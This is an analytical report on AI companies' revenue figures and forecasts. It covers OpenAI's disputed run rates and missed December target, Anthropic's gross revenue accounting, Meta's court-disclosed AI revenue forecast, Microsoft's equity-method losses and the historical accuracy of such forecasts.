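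Most reports explained the $20 billion gap as the difference between gross and net revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected the September story and said the $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method. Mills added that both companies' methods comply with American accounting rules.

But the gap looks too large for this explanation, because switching from net to gross revenue adds back only the share that partners keep. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to the Reuters analysis carried by KSL. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion a year in partner sales, which is more than OpenAI's total sales on any count. Even if all $70 billion had come through partners, they would have had to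 keep 29% of it.

The difference between gross and net reporting better explains the gap if OpenAI's own figure leaves out some partner sales entirely. Reuters says that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, does not include sales through partners such as Amazon and Google, and OpenAI no longer receives anything from Microsoft's sales on its Azure cloud service. If OpenAI's figure excludes everything these customers pay, they would need to be spending $20 billion a year on its models through cloud providers to account for the gap. That is possible, but adding Microsoft's sales would not make OpenAI's figure comparable to Anthropic's, because OpenAI receives no money from those sales.

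The mistaken multiplication is more likely than partner revenue to explain most of the gap. It produces the reported number from public figures, and nobody has published a figure for partner sales that would do the same. Partner revenue still contributed to the gap, because the $40 billion the investor apparently started from included some of it.

OpenAI did little to clear up the confusion over the two figures. It declined to comment to Bloomberg and did not respond to Reuters, and The Information reported that OpenAI had not disputed the earlier figures. A private company has no general duty to correct press reports, and correcting one invites questions about others. But OpenAI was in talks with investors at the time, and for nine days the publicly reported sales figure was 40% higher than the one in its own documents.

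### OpenAI's earlier complaint about Anthropic

In April 2026, five months before the $70 billion figure appeared, OpenAI's new revenue chief, Denise Dresser, criticized Anthropic's use of gross revenue in an internal memo that The Verge obtained. According to Gizmodo, Dresser wrote that Anthropic was "grossing up" its revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI believed that this overstated Anthropic's $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion. Subtracting that amount leaves about $22 billion, just below OpenAI's own $24 billion.

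Reuters's percentages give a much smaller overstatement. If half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud partners and the partners kept 16%, switching to net revenue would have removed

$30 billion × 0.5 × 0.16 = $2.4 billion,

and left Anthropic ahead at $27.6 billion. To reach Dresser's $8 billion, the partners would have had to keep more than half of what customers paid through them. Reuters's figure of one half is for 2025, so the exact number for April may differ, but probably not by enough to rescue Dresser's.

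Dresser had a fair point that the two companies' run rates were not comparable. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* says run rates are easy to attack because private companies reveal so little about how they calculate them. OpenAI was also about to face the same accounting question more often. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in the same memo, Dresser called demand through OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon's cloud business "frankly staggering" and wanted to make the partnership a major sales channel.

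By September Anthropic was well ahead on either method. Its run rate at the end of that month was near $71 billion, or about $65 billion after subtracting the partners' share at Reuters's percentages. OpenAI's was almost $50 billion. For a like-for-like comparison, investors could more safely have converted Anthropic's figure to net, since more was known about its partner sales than about OpenAI's.

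### The forecast of $70 billion by year-end

On 9 October, the day after the *Financial Times* story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had told investors in its latest funding talks that it expected its run rate to be at least $70 billion by the end of 2026. People familiar with the matter said most of the growth would come from businesses. Within two weeks, "$70 billion" had appeared in the news first as OpenAI's current sales and then as a forecast for December. A reader who missed the change could have concluded that OpenAI expected no growth for three months or, in December, that its sales had fallen from $70 billion to $50 billion.

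The forecast looked reasonable because it assumed a marked slowdown. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months requires growth of 12% a month, and OpenAI had just averaged 21%. The company also faced competition from Anthropic, which Reuters's sources said was set to reach $100 billion by year-end. But nearly all of OpenAI's recent growth had come in two months, which is a short record for even a cautious forecast.

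### The shortfall in December

In the first days of December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had ended November with a run rate of roughly $50 billion, about where it had been two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations. A run rate of $50 billion is 20% below $62.5 billion. If OpenAI had grown steadily from $50 billion at the end of September towards $70 billion at the end of December, it would have stood at

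$50 billion × 1.4^(2/3) ≈ $62.6 billion

at the end of November. The match suggests that the internal expectation was the forecast OpenAI had shown investors in October and not a stretch goal for its sales staff. Both percentages are rounded, so it may be a coincidence. 中财网's *OpenAI收入目标落空拖累AI芯片股重挫* (2026), a brief Chinese market report, describes the shortfall as 20% below the target for the quarter. On that reading OpenAI's internal target for December was only $62.5 billion, below what it had told investors to expect.

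OpenAI would now have to grow by 40% in December to reach $70 billion. Advertising won't make up the difference, since even at its Cyber Monday peak it had a run rate of $3 billion, or 6% of the company's total.

The miss contrasts with OpenAI's good record on annual revenue, mostly because a December run rate, unlike the year's total, includes none of the sales already booked by October. The full-year projection of about $35 billion is not in danger. If OpenAI took in about $5.5 billion in the first quarter, as its run rates suggest, and its run rate stays at $50 billion through December, then

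5.5 + 6.7 + 10 + 12.5 = $34.7 billion.

OpenAI had other disappointments earlier in 2026. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, and in August Wheatley (2026) criticized OpenAI's growth in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. OpenAI also reached a billion weekly ChatGPT users about eight months later than it had reportedly hoped.

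### The reported causes and OpenAI's reply

The *Journal*'s sources at least partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, though he praised its ability to operate a computer. Landymore adds that existing customers had not increased their spending, according to insiders.

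If sales were already flat in October, GPT-6.2 cannot be the reason, because it came out only in November. 鲍 reported in early October that OpenAI had suspended the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed internal safety standards. New models often bring in new spending, and OpenAI may have lost some weeks of it because of the suspension, although none of the *Journal*'s reported explanations mentions this.

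Forlini also describes growing competition. Anthropic's strength with business customers is a plausible cause of the missed target, since its run rate rose 14% in October. Google's Neon model, which appeared in late November, and Amazon's Ergo, which appeared in the first days of December, are much less plausible causes because they came too late to have held back sales for two months. They matter more for future sales.

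OpenAI did not deny the plateau. A spokesperson told Forlini that advertising was "scaling rapidly", pointed to the company's cybersecurity products, and said that the run rate of its business sales had doubled in the third quarter. But that quarter ended just as the plateau began. If business sales had kept growing quickly in October and November, OpenAI could have cited that growth instead of the older figure.

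### The newest forecasts

New forecasts of OpenAI's revenue and cash burn became public in the same week. EconoTimes reports projected revenue of $105 billion in 2027, and projected cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The revenue forecast for 2027 is up 69% from $62 billion. In February, OpenAI had expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. The two-year total has barely changed, from $82 billion to $85 billion, but much more of it now falls in 2026.

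EconoTimes warns that nobody has defined the $105 billion. It could be recognised revenue for the year or a run rate, and how demanding the forecast is depends on which, and on the run rate at which OpenAI starts the year. With steady growth, OpenAI's run rate would have to multiply during 2027 by:

| Run rate at the start of 2027 | If $105 billion is the year's revenue | If $105 billion is the year-end run rate |
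|---|---|---|
| $70 billion, as forecast | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| $50 billion, as in November | 3.8 | 2.1 |

If the figure is the year's revenue, the missed target makes it far harder to reach. Starting from $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow by about 12% a month throughout 2027, the same pace it forecast for the last quarter of 2026 and failed to reach in October and November. It is not public whether the people who made the 2027 forecast already knew about the plateau.

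Investors have become harder to persuade. In October OpenAI was discussing raising about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and, according to the *Financial Times*, struggling to get it. Landymore puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. The company is in no immediate danger of running out of money, though. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which, if it is cash, is three times the expected cash burn for 2027.

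### How markets reacted

Shares of companies that supply AI developers with chips and data centres fell after both reports.

| | 8 October, at the close | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | −1.25% | −1.8% (Nasdaq 100 futures, before the open) |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −0.6% (futures, before the open) |
| Nvidia | −2.9% | −8% (during the day) |
| Oracle | −5.5% | fell |
| CoreWeave | −8% | −12% (during the day) |

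The October figures come from Wheatley; 鲍 reports a 1.4% fall in the Nasdaq. For December, the futures figures come from 中财网 and the falls in Nvidia and CoreWeave from Forlini. *OpenAI's $50B Revenue Plateau Sparks Selloff Across Nvidia* (Prior, 2026) includes Oracle and the chip designer Broadcom among the shares that fell.

OpenAI was not the only news on either day. On 8 October both indexes had opened lower before the *Financial Times* published its story, although they fell faster afterwards. The day before, the site that carried 鲍's article had reported that a lack of electricity might stall another of Oracle's giant data centres.

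The causes are harder to separate on 4 December. New figures showed that the United States had lost about 6,000 jobs in November, the yield on ten-year government bonds was above 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week. Higher rates reduce the present value of profits far in the future, so they tend to hurt fast-growing technology companies most. Nvidia also faced the aftermath of a Senate hearing the day before, where its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had testified.

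Comparing the two days suggests that the hearing affected Nvidia. CoreWeave fell one and a half times as much in December as in October, while Nvidia fell almost three times as much. CoreWeave rents out AI computing and has OpenAI as a major customer, so news about OpenAI should affect it more than Nvidia. Something other than that news probably caused part of Nvidia's 8% fall.

### Why a leak about OpenAI moves its suppliers' shares

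Investors can't sell OpenAI shares on an exchange, so when they hear bad news about the company, many sell shares in companies that depend on it. Oracle and CoreWeave have large contracts to provide OpenAI with computing, and those contracts are worth less if OpenAI may be unable to pay. If OpenAI's run rate stayed at $50 billion throughout 2027 and it cut no spending, it would take in $50 billion instead of $105 billion and burn about $95 billion of cash instead of $40 billion. Its $130 billion would last about a year and four months.

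Debt magnifies the effect. Suppose a data-centre company has contracts worth $100 and debts of $60, which leaves $40 for its shareholders. If investors decide the contracts are worth only $95, the shareholders' part falls to $35. A 5% fall in the value of the contracts has cut the value of the shares by 12.5%. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily to build its data centres, which is one reason its shares swing more than Nvidia's.

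Leaked run rates also affect companies that sell little to OpenAI directly. According to 鲍, the *Financial Times* called OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates the single most important indicator of global AI demand. If customers are buying less AI than expected, data-centre owners may order fewer chips from all suppliers.

This makes the October reaction look partly mistaken. The *Financial Times* story didn't reduce what OpenAI's customers spent. If gross and net accounting explained the gap, total demand for OpenAI's models was as high as investors had thought, and only OpenAI's share of the money was smaller. That would be a reason to worry about Oracle and CoreWeave, which OpenAI has to pay, but hardly about Nvidia, whose chips run the models whichever company collects the revenue. If the $70 billion was an error in multiplication, demand was lower than investors had believed, and selling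 chip shares made more sense.

The December news was about actual sales. Anthropic's share price was roughly flat on 4 December, but it should have fallen if investors had taken OpenAI's plateau as a sign that demand for AI in general was weakening. They may have thought that OpenAI was losing customers to its rivals, although a single day's price is weak evidence.

### What a two-month plateau can show

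OpenAI has not explained its run-rate formula. According to Landymore's partial description, OpenAI takes its revenue from active subscriptions in a recent period and adds a yearly projection of usage based on recent data. If the projection only scales recent usage up to a full year, the method resembles Anthropic's. If it assumes that usage will grow, the run rate includes a forecast, and changing that assumption could change the run rate without any change in sales.

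Both figures are rounded, so sales may not have been flat. "Almost $50 billion" in September could mean $48 billion, and "roughly $50 billion" in November could mean $52 billion, which would be growth of 8% in two months. Sales may also have shrunk slightly. It is much more certain that OpenAI missed its target, because the company apparently expected growth of about 25% over those months, and that gap is too large to be explained by rounding.

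Thanksgiving can't explain it either. If OpenAI uses a 28-day window, as Anthropic does, the one ending on 30 November had 20 weekdays, and many Americans took two of them off. Even if all business use had stopped on both days, usage fees would have been only about 10% lower, and subscriptions and most foreign customers would have been unaffected.

The plateau is much weaker evidence about 2027, because OpenAI's run rate has grown in bursts. It grew by about a quarter between April and the end of July, then by two thirds in the next two months. Anthropic's growth picked up just as suddenly in October.

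Fourth-quarter revenue will be a better test than another run rate. If OpenAI's run rate stays near $50 billion through December, the company should book about $12.5 billion for the quarter, compared with about $15 billion if the run rate had grown steadily to $70 billion. Investors in the funding round may see that number early in 2027, but everyone else will have to wait for another leak or OpenAI's prospectus.

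## Forecasts and figures from courts and business partners

Figures from lawsuits and partners' accounts look more trustworthy than those in a pitch to investors, since nobody prepared them to sell shares. But they are often harder to interpret, because their original readers already knew what each number meant.

### Meta's forecast of up to $1.4 trillion

Thirteen authors sued Meta for copying their books to train its Llama models. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", but a commercial purpose counts against the copier. Meta let people download Llama free and said it hoped to recoup its investment one day. In response, *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) cites Meta's internal forecast of its revenue from generative AI. The amounts are illegible in the public copy.

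In 2024, Meta expected generative-AI revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion by 2035. These estimates became public in refiled court briefs after Judge Vince Chhabria refused Meta's request to keep them secret. His *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025) allowed Meta to hide the names of companies it was negotiating with, but not its revenue estimates.

"By 2035" could mean revenue in that year or the total up to then. Chhabria's ruling two months later, the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), describes the larger figures as revenue "over the next ten years", which points to a total. The two readings imply very different businesses. If revenue grows by the same percentage every year from 2025 to 2035, they give:

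| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 ($ billion) | 2 | 3 |
| If the forecast is a total for 2026 to 2035: | | |
| – revenue in 2035 ($ billion) | about 165 | about 575 |
| – growth per year | 56% | 69% |
| If the forecast is for 2035 alone: | | |
| – revenue in 2035 ($ billion) | 460 | 1,400 |
| – growth per year | 72% | 85% |

At the low end, AI revenue in 2035 would be about equal to Meta's 2024 advertising revenue on the first reading and nearly three times that on the second.

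It is also unclear what Meta counted. The court documents do not define a generative AI product, according to TechCrunch's *Meta forecasted it would make $1.4T in revenue from generative AI* (2025). The same case revealed that cloud companies that host Llama share some of their revenue with Meta, according to the OECD's *Court filing reveals Meta profits from Llama AI amidst copyright lawsuit* (2025). But one brief, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025), uses the phrase "Gen-AI-driven revenue", which could also include extra advertising that Meta sells because AI improves its apps.

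This makes even the 2025 forecast impossible to check. Meta's accounts for that year separate advertising, other app revenue and its Reality Labs hardware business, but they don't list generative AI revenue. In October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $60 billion a year through Meta's fully automated AI tools. If all of that counts as generative AI revenue, Meta made at least 20 times its forecast, but those tools do much more than generate content, and advertisers would have spent a lot of the money on Meta anyway. Meta may have missed the forecast if only direct sales of AI count.

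Meta's forecast was an internal document, not a pitch to investors, but a team that wants a bigger budget still has a reason to show its bosses a large number. The top of the range is also three times the bottom, so whoever made the forecast apparently had little confidence in any one figure.

Meta won on the authors' main claim. Chhabria agreed that Meta had developed Llama for commercial reasons, but found that training a model was so different from reading a book that the commercial purpose mattered less. He also used expected AI revenue against the industry, reasoning that companies that expected to make billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay copyright holders if they had to. The US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a summary of the ruling, says that Meta stood to make "significant profits". But the forecast was for revenue, and Meta could receive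 all of it and still lose money.

### OpenAI's losses in Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft has to publish quarterly accounts, and until late 2025 it owned about a third of OpenAI. It accounts for its stake using the equity method, which applies when an investor has significant influence over a company but doesn't control it. The investor includes its share of the company's profit or loss in its own results. If a company loses $100 and the investor owns 30%, the investor reports a loss of $30, and an outsider who knows the size of the stake can calculate the full $100 loss.

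For the quarter to the end of September 2025, Microsoft reported that OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. The Deep Dive's *Microsoft Filing Implies $11.5B Loss For OpenAI* divides this by Microsoft's 27% stake:

$3.1 billion ÷ 0.27 ≈ $11.5 billion.

An analyst at the research firm Bernstein reached about $12 billion by another route, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*. The analyst started from a loss of $4.1 billion and a stake of 32.5%. There are four ways to combine the two losses and the two stakes, and the estimates differ by almost $6 billion:

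| Microsoft's loss | Divided by 27% | Divided by 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion, after tax | $11.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | $15.2 billion | $12.6 billion |

Bernstein used the right inputs. The $3.1 billion figure is smaller because it subtracts Microsoft's tax saving from the loss, which has nothing to do with OpenAI's results. Microsoft's stake fell to 27% only when OpenAI reorganised in October, after the quarter had ended. The popular $11.5 billion estimate uses both figures. The $3.1 billion makes it too low and the 27% makes it too high, and the two errors nearly cancel out.

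Even a correct estimate of the loss is a poor guide to cash burn. OpenAI burned only about $8 billion in all of 2025, though The Deep Dive took the estimate as a sign of how fast it was burning money. OpenAI's operating loss that year averaged $5.2 billion a quarter. Most of the difference between that and the estimated loss probably comes from the fair-value charge on investors' convertible interests, which cost OpenAI no cash. The $9 billion loss for 2025 in OpenAI's investor documents seems to have been a forecast of cash burn, so the estimate doesn't contradict it.

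The calculation also assumes that owners share losses in proportion to their stakes, but OpenAI's arrangements were more complicated. According to Zitron, its audited accounts show a net loss of $8.84 billion for 2024 and assign $3.74 billion of it to outside members, with no explanation of the split. If OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft divided losses by another formula, dividing by Microsoft's stake gives the wrong total.

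An investor using the equity method also normally stops recording losses once they have reduced the value of its investment to zero. By September 2025 Microsoft had paid in $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI, and it had recorded losses of very roughly $9 billion since mid-2024. If this had continued much longer, Microsoft could have stopped recording its share of OpenAI's losses even as those losses kept growing.

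The reorganisation made the method unreliable for a different reason, which is that an investor can record a gain when its stake is diluted. For example, an investor that owns 30% of a company with $10 of net assets has a share of $3. If other investors put in another $10 and its stake falls to 25%, its share becomes 25% of $20, or $5. It can then record a gain of $2 although the company has earned nothing. Microsoft recorded a gain of this kind. According to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), it reported a net gain of $5.9 billion on OpenAI for the nine months to March 2026. Dividing that by its 27% stake would suggest that OpenAI had made a profit of $22 billion, when it was losing billions.

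Microsoft also decides how much detail to give. In its accounts for the year to June 2025, it put $4.7 billion of expenses under "other, net" without saying how much came from OpenAI, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense* complains. In one quarter of 2024, it attributed a $683 million loss "primarily" to investments including OpenAI, which Calcbench's *Microsoft and Its OpenAI Losses* (2025) notes could have meant 51% of the loss or nearly all of it. Investors did not learn until a year later that it meant nearly all.

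### What OpenAI's payments to Microsoft imply

OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue under their partnership. In November 2025 Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, published the amounts from leaked documents. Dividing a payment by 0.2 should give the revenue behind it. For 2024,

$493.8 million ÷ 0.2 = $2.47 billion,

but OpenAI had reportedly taken in $3.7 billion that year. The shortfall was larger in 2025.

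| Period | Payment to Microsoft ($ million) | Implied revenue ($ billion) | Reported revenue ($ billion) | Implied ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 493.8 | 2.47 | 3.7 | 67% |
| First half of 2025 | 454.7 | 2.27 | 4.3 | 53% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 411.1 | 2.06 | – | – |

Zitron called the revenue figures implied by the payments minimums, but he wrote that he could see no way for OpenAI to reach its 2025 forecast of $13 billion and suspected that it had measured annualised revenue creatively. Audited accounts that he obtained seven months later showed that the estimates from the payments were far too low. The accounts confirmed the reported revenue for 2024 and showed that OpenAI had met its forecast for 2025.

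The most popular explanation is that the leaked amounts are what remained after subtracting Microsoft's own payments to OpenAI. Microsoft pays OpenAI about 20% of what it earns from its search engine Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service. The explanation comes from a source quoted in TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025), and The Decoder repeats it.

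The audited accounts suggest that this is only part of the answer. On $4.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2025, a 20% share is $860 million, $405 million more than the documents show. But Microsoft paid OpenAI just $303 million in the whole of 2025, according to Zitron's later article. Even if every dollar of that had arrived by June, about $100 million would still be missing. (The $303 million may not cover every kind of payment, in which case subtraction could explain more.)

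Some of OpenAI's revenue may also have been exempt from Microsoft's 20% share. The Verge, which Zitron quotes, described the share as applying to ChatGPT and the API. If it didn't apply to the $867 million that SoftBank paid in 2025, Microsoft would have received $173 million less that year. Together the two explanations could just about account for the gap in the first half, but only if most of the money from both Microsoft and SoftBank came early in the year.

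A single lower percentage wouldn't explain the payments on its own, because they equalled 13.3% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 10.6% in the first half of 2025. Late payment is also an unlikely explanation, since Zitron says the documents assign each amount to the quarter it relates to.

The payments were a better guide to growth. They rose by 66% between the second and third quarters of 2025, a sign of the surge that doubled OpenAI's revenue in the second half of the year. Zitron's table included this increase when he doubted the $13 billion forecast.

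According to the same documents, OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference, the computing needed to run its models, in the first nine months of 2025. Its audited accounts list a total cost of revenue of only $7.5 billion for the full year. Both figures can be right, because a company also runs its models for research, and accountants don't include that in the cost of revenue. The accounts show $6.6 billion of expenses to Microsoft outside research and development for the year, so if the leaked figure is accurate, OpenAI must have booked at least $2 billion of the inference spending as research.

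Future payments may reveal less about OpenAI's revenue. In May 2026 GeekWire, a technology news site, relayed a report from The Information that a new agreement caps the payments at $38 billion in total. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, probably in 2028 on its February 2026 forecast if the count started in 2026. After that, Microsoft would receive nothing more from this arrangement, however much OpenAI's revenue grew.

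### Forecasts in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company in court of abandoning its non-profit mission and Microsoft of helping. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge adopted its verdict. The case made some old financial documents public.

The most widely reported figure is a $92 billion return on a $13 billion investment in OpenAI, which appeared in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. The $92 billion was apparently a term of the deal rather than a projection or a target in the usual sense. At the time, OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn, and according to California Insider, the deal set $92 billion as a "target redemption amount". From 2025 the amount was to grow by 20% a year until OpenAI had paid it, which would more than double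 it within four years. GeekWire describes the memo as projecting the return, and Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a target.

A cap on returns shows what Microsoft could receive if OpenAI did extremely well, but not how likely Microsoft thought that was. When Musk's lawyer asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about the memo, he replied that the return could just as easily have been zero. Musk's side had a strong reason to present the number as an expectation, because it wanted the jury to see a company expecting a fortune from a charity.

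In notes filed as another exhibit, Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive in 2022, wrote that the goal people mentioned most that year was $100 million of revenue. According to GeekWire's earlier article on the filings, Altman had told employees that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to hit this target before it made another investment, of up to $10 billion. If the target was for the year's revenue, OpenAI's reported $28 million missed it by 72%, and Microsoft invested the $10 billion anyway in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT became hugely popular.

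That miss matters for judging OpenAI's record because reporters never saw the forecast at the time. The forecasts they did obtain from the company's pitches for 2023 to 2025 all proved accurate or too low. OpenAI may have missed other targets that no lawsuit has revealed.

The trial also produced a spending forecast. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified under oath that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The oath makes it more likely that OpenAI's managers really expected this, but it doesn't make them better at predicting spending.

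Testimony can be out of date by the time a jury hears it. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter said in a recording played at the trial that the company's total revenue from its relationship with OpenAI was about $9.5 billion (Quartz, 2026). But OpenAI's audited accounts show $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft in 2025 alone. Wetter probably gave his figure for an earlier date or counted only some of the revenue.

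### How the sources compare

| Source | Who selected or released it, and why | What was missing | Age when it became public | Whether anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI revenue forecast | Authors' lawyers, to show a commercial purpose | Definition of AI revenue, assumptions | About 10 months | No, since Meta doesn't report AI revenue separately |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses | Microsoft, because it has to publish accounts | OpenAI's own accounts, how owners split losses | About a month | Roughly, against OpenAI's annual accounts |
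| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | An unknown source, for unknown reasons | Payments in the other direction, exempt revenue | Up to 20 months | Yes, and the implied revenue was too low |
| Exhibits in Musk v. OpenAI | Mostly Musk's lawyers, to show a pursuit of profit | The rest of the companies' plans | Three to four years | The 2022 target, yes |

Figures disclosed reluctantly are less likely to have been invented or embellished for investors, but they did not produce more accurate estimates of OpenAI's revenue. The forecast OpenAI gave investors in early 2025 was within 3% of that year's revenue, while the leaked payments accounted for only about half of its first-half revenue. OpenAI knew what its forecast measured, whereas outsiders had to guess what the payments left out.

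These sources are more useful for learning what companies would rather not tell investors. OpenAI would not have mentioned in a pitch that it had missed its 2022 target by almost three quarters, and Meta did not want to publish a forecast that made its free models look so valuable. That forecast became public only because the authors' lawyers asked for it and a judge refused to keep it secret.

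## How accurate such forecasts are and how far to discount them

Most forecasts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales up to the end of 2026 can now be compared with an actual or estimated result, but nobody outside Meta can check Meta's forecast. The table lists the forecasts and results in billions of dollars. The horizon runs from the date of the forecast to the end of the period it covers, and a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low. The full-year results for 2026 are estimates that assume sales stay near their latest reported pace through December.

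| Forecast and its date | Horizon | Source | Measure | Forecast | Result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for 2022 (2022) | under 1 year | Court exhibit | Target, probably for revenue | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| OpenAI for 2023 (December 2022) | 1 year | People briefed on a pitch | Revenue | 0.2 | about 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI for 2024 (December 2022) | 2 years | People briefed on a pitch | Revenue | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
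| OpenAI for 2024 (September 2024) | 3 months | Investor documents | Revenue | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI for 2025 (September 2024) | 15 months | Investor documents | Revenue | 11.6 | 13.1 | 1.13 |
| OpenAI for 2025 (early 2025) | 11 months | Investor documents | Revenue | 12.7 | 13.1 | 1.03 |
| OpenAI for 2025 (summer 2025) | 5 months | Investor documents | Revenue | 13.0 | 13.1 | 1.01 |
| OpenAI for 2026 (early 2025) | nearly 2 years | Investor documents | Revenue | 29 | about 35 | 1.2 |
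| OpenAI for 2026 (February 2026) | 10 months | Press leak | Revenue | 30 | about 35 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI for 2026 (spring 2026) | 9 months | Press leak | Advertising revenue | 2.5 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| OpenAI for the end of 2026 (October 2026) | under 3 months | Funding talks | Run rate | 70 | about 50 in November | 0.7 |
| Anthropic for 2025 (early 2025) | 10 months | Press leak | Revenue, base case | 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
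| Anthropic for 2025 (early 2025) | 10 months | Press leak | Revenue, best case | 4 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| Anthropic for the end of 2026 (December 2025) | 1 year | Press leak | Run rate | 32 | 81 in October | 2.5 |
| Anthropic for 2026 (early 2026) | 11 months | Press leak | Revenue, best case | 18 | about 53 | 2.9 |
| Anthropic for the second quarter of 2026 (spring 2026) | 1 to 2 months | Press leak | Revenue | 10.9 | 11.6 | 1.06 |
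| Goldman Sachs on Anthropic for 2026 (November 2026) | under 2 months | Bank's briefing | Revenue | 52 | about 53 | 1.0 |
| Meta for 2025 (2024) | about 1 year | Court brief | AI revenue, undefined | 2 to 3 | not published | – |

Excluding the 2022 target, nine of these are the companies' own forecasts of total revenue for a full year, made at least nine months before the year ended. All nine were too low. The median ratio of actual to forecast revenue is 1.2, and the highest is 5. Even the optimistic forecasts for later years now look modest. In mid-2025 The Information put the two companies' combined optimistic forecasts for 2027 at $85 billion, and they will probably take in about $88 billion in 2026.

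The three forecasts that were too high were of other kinds: a target set before ChatGPT's release, a forecast for OpenAI's new advertising business and a forecast of a year-end run rate.

OpenAI's full-year forecasts since September 2024 have come within about 20% of its actual revenue. Anthropic's base case for 2025 was less than half its actual revenue, and its best case for 2026 was about a third. OpenAI was mostly extending a subscription business it already knew, while much of Anthropic's growth came from programming agents, which were new.

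All nine forecasts were too low, but this is weaker evidence of a general tendency than it looks. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the nine were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. But the nine cover only two companies, and several are for the same year, so one surprise can make two or three of them wrong at once. Two independent companies would both beat their forecasts one time in four by chance, and OpenAI and Anthropic aren't independent, because both depend on the same boom in demand for AI.

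Reporters also cover the two companies because they have grown so fast. An AI start-up that promised investors $1 billion in revenue in 2023 and closed a year later would probably not be in the table.

### Forecasts by other young companies

A good record of forecasting revenue one year ahead is weak evidence that a five-year forecast will be accurate. *Biases in multi-year management financial forecasts* (Armstrong, Davila and colleagues, 2007) studied forecasts by private, venture-backed American companies, which slightly underestimated their revenue one year ahead and hugely overestimated it five years ahead. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have also underestimated their revenue one year ahead, but none of their five-year forecasts has come due.

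IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias*, a business school's summary of the research, gives the sizes of the errors. On average the companies overstated their profits by 35% one year ahead, 67% three years ahead and 122% five years ahead. Revenue errors depended heavily on the industry:

| Industry | Revenue forecast one year ahead | Revenue forecast five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 49% too high | 305% too high |
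| Retail | 41% too low | 3% too high |

The researchers chose these industries because outsiders find a patent much harder to value than a shop's stock. A frontier AI company is closer to biotechnology in this respect, since much of its value lies in research that investors can't inspect. But many biotechnology companies have nothing to sell for years, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic already have billions of dollars in sales.

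IESE Insight suggests that the companies bias their forecasts deliberately. A modest sales forecast for next year makes the business look prudent and in need of capital, and a high profit forecast for the distant future raises the price that investors will pay. Ordinary optimism could also explain the distant overestimates, but not why the same managers would underestimate next year's sales.

Some companies overestimate the next year's revenue, though. Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders* reports that companies in the portfolios of two large European venture-capital investors overestimated it by 22% on average. Founders overestimated it by 15% and other managers by 27%. These companies made the forecasts for investors who had already put money in, so they had less to gain from beating them at the next funding round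 than a company still looking for investors.

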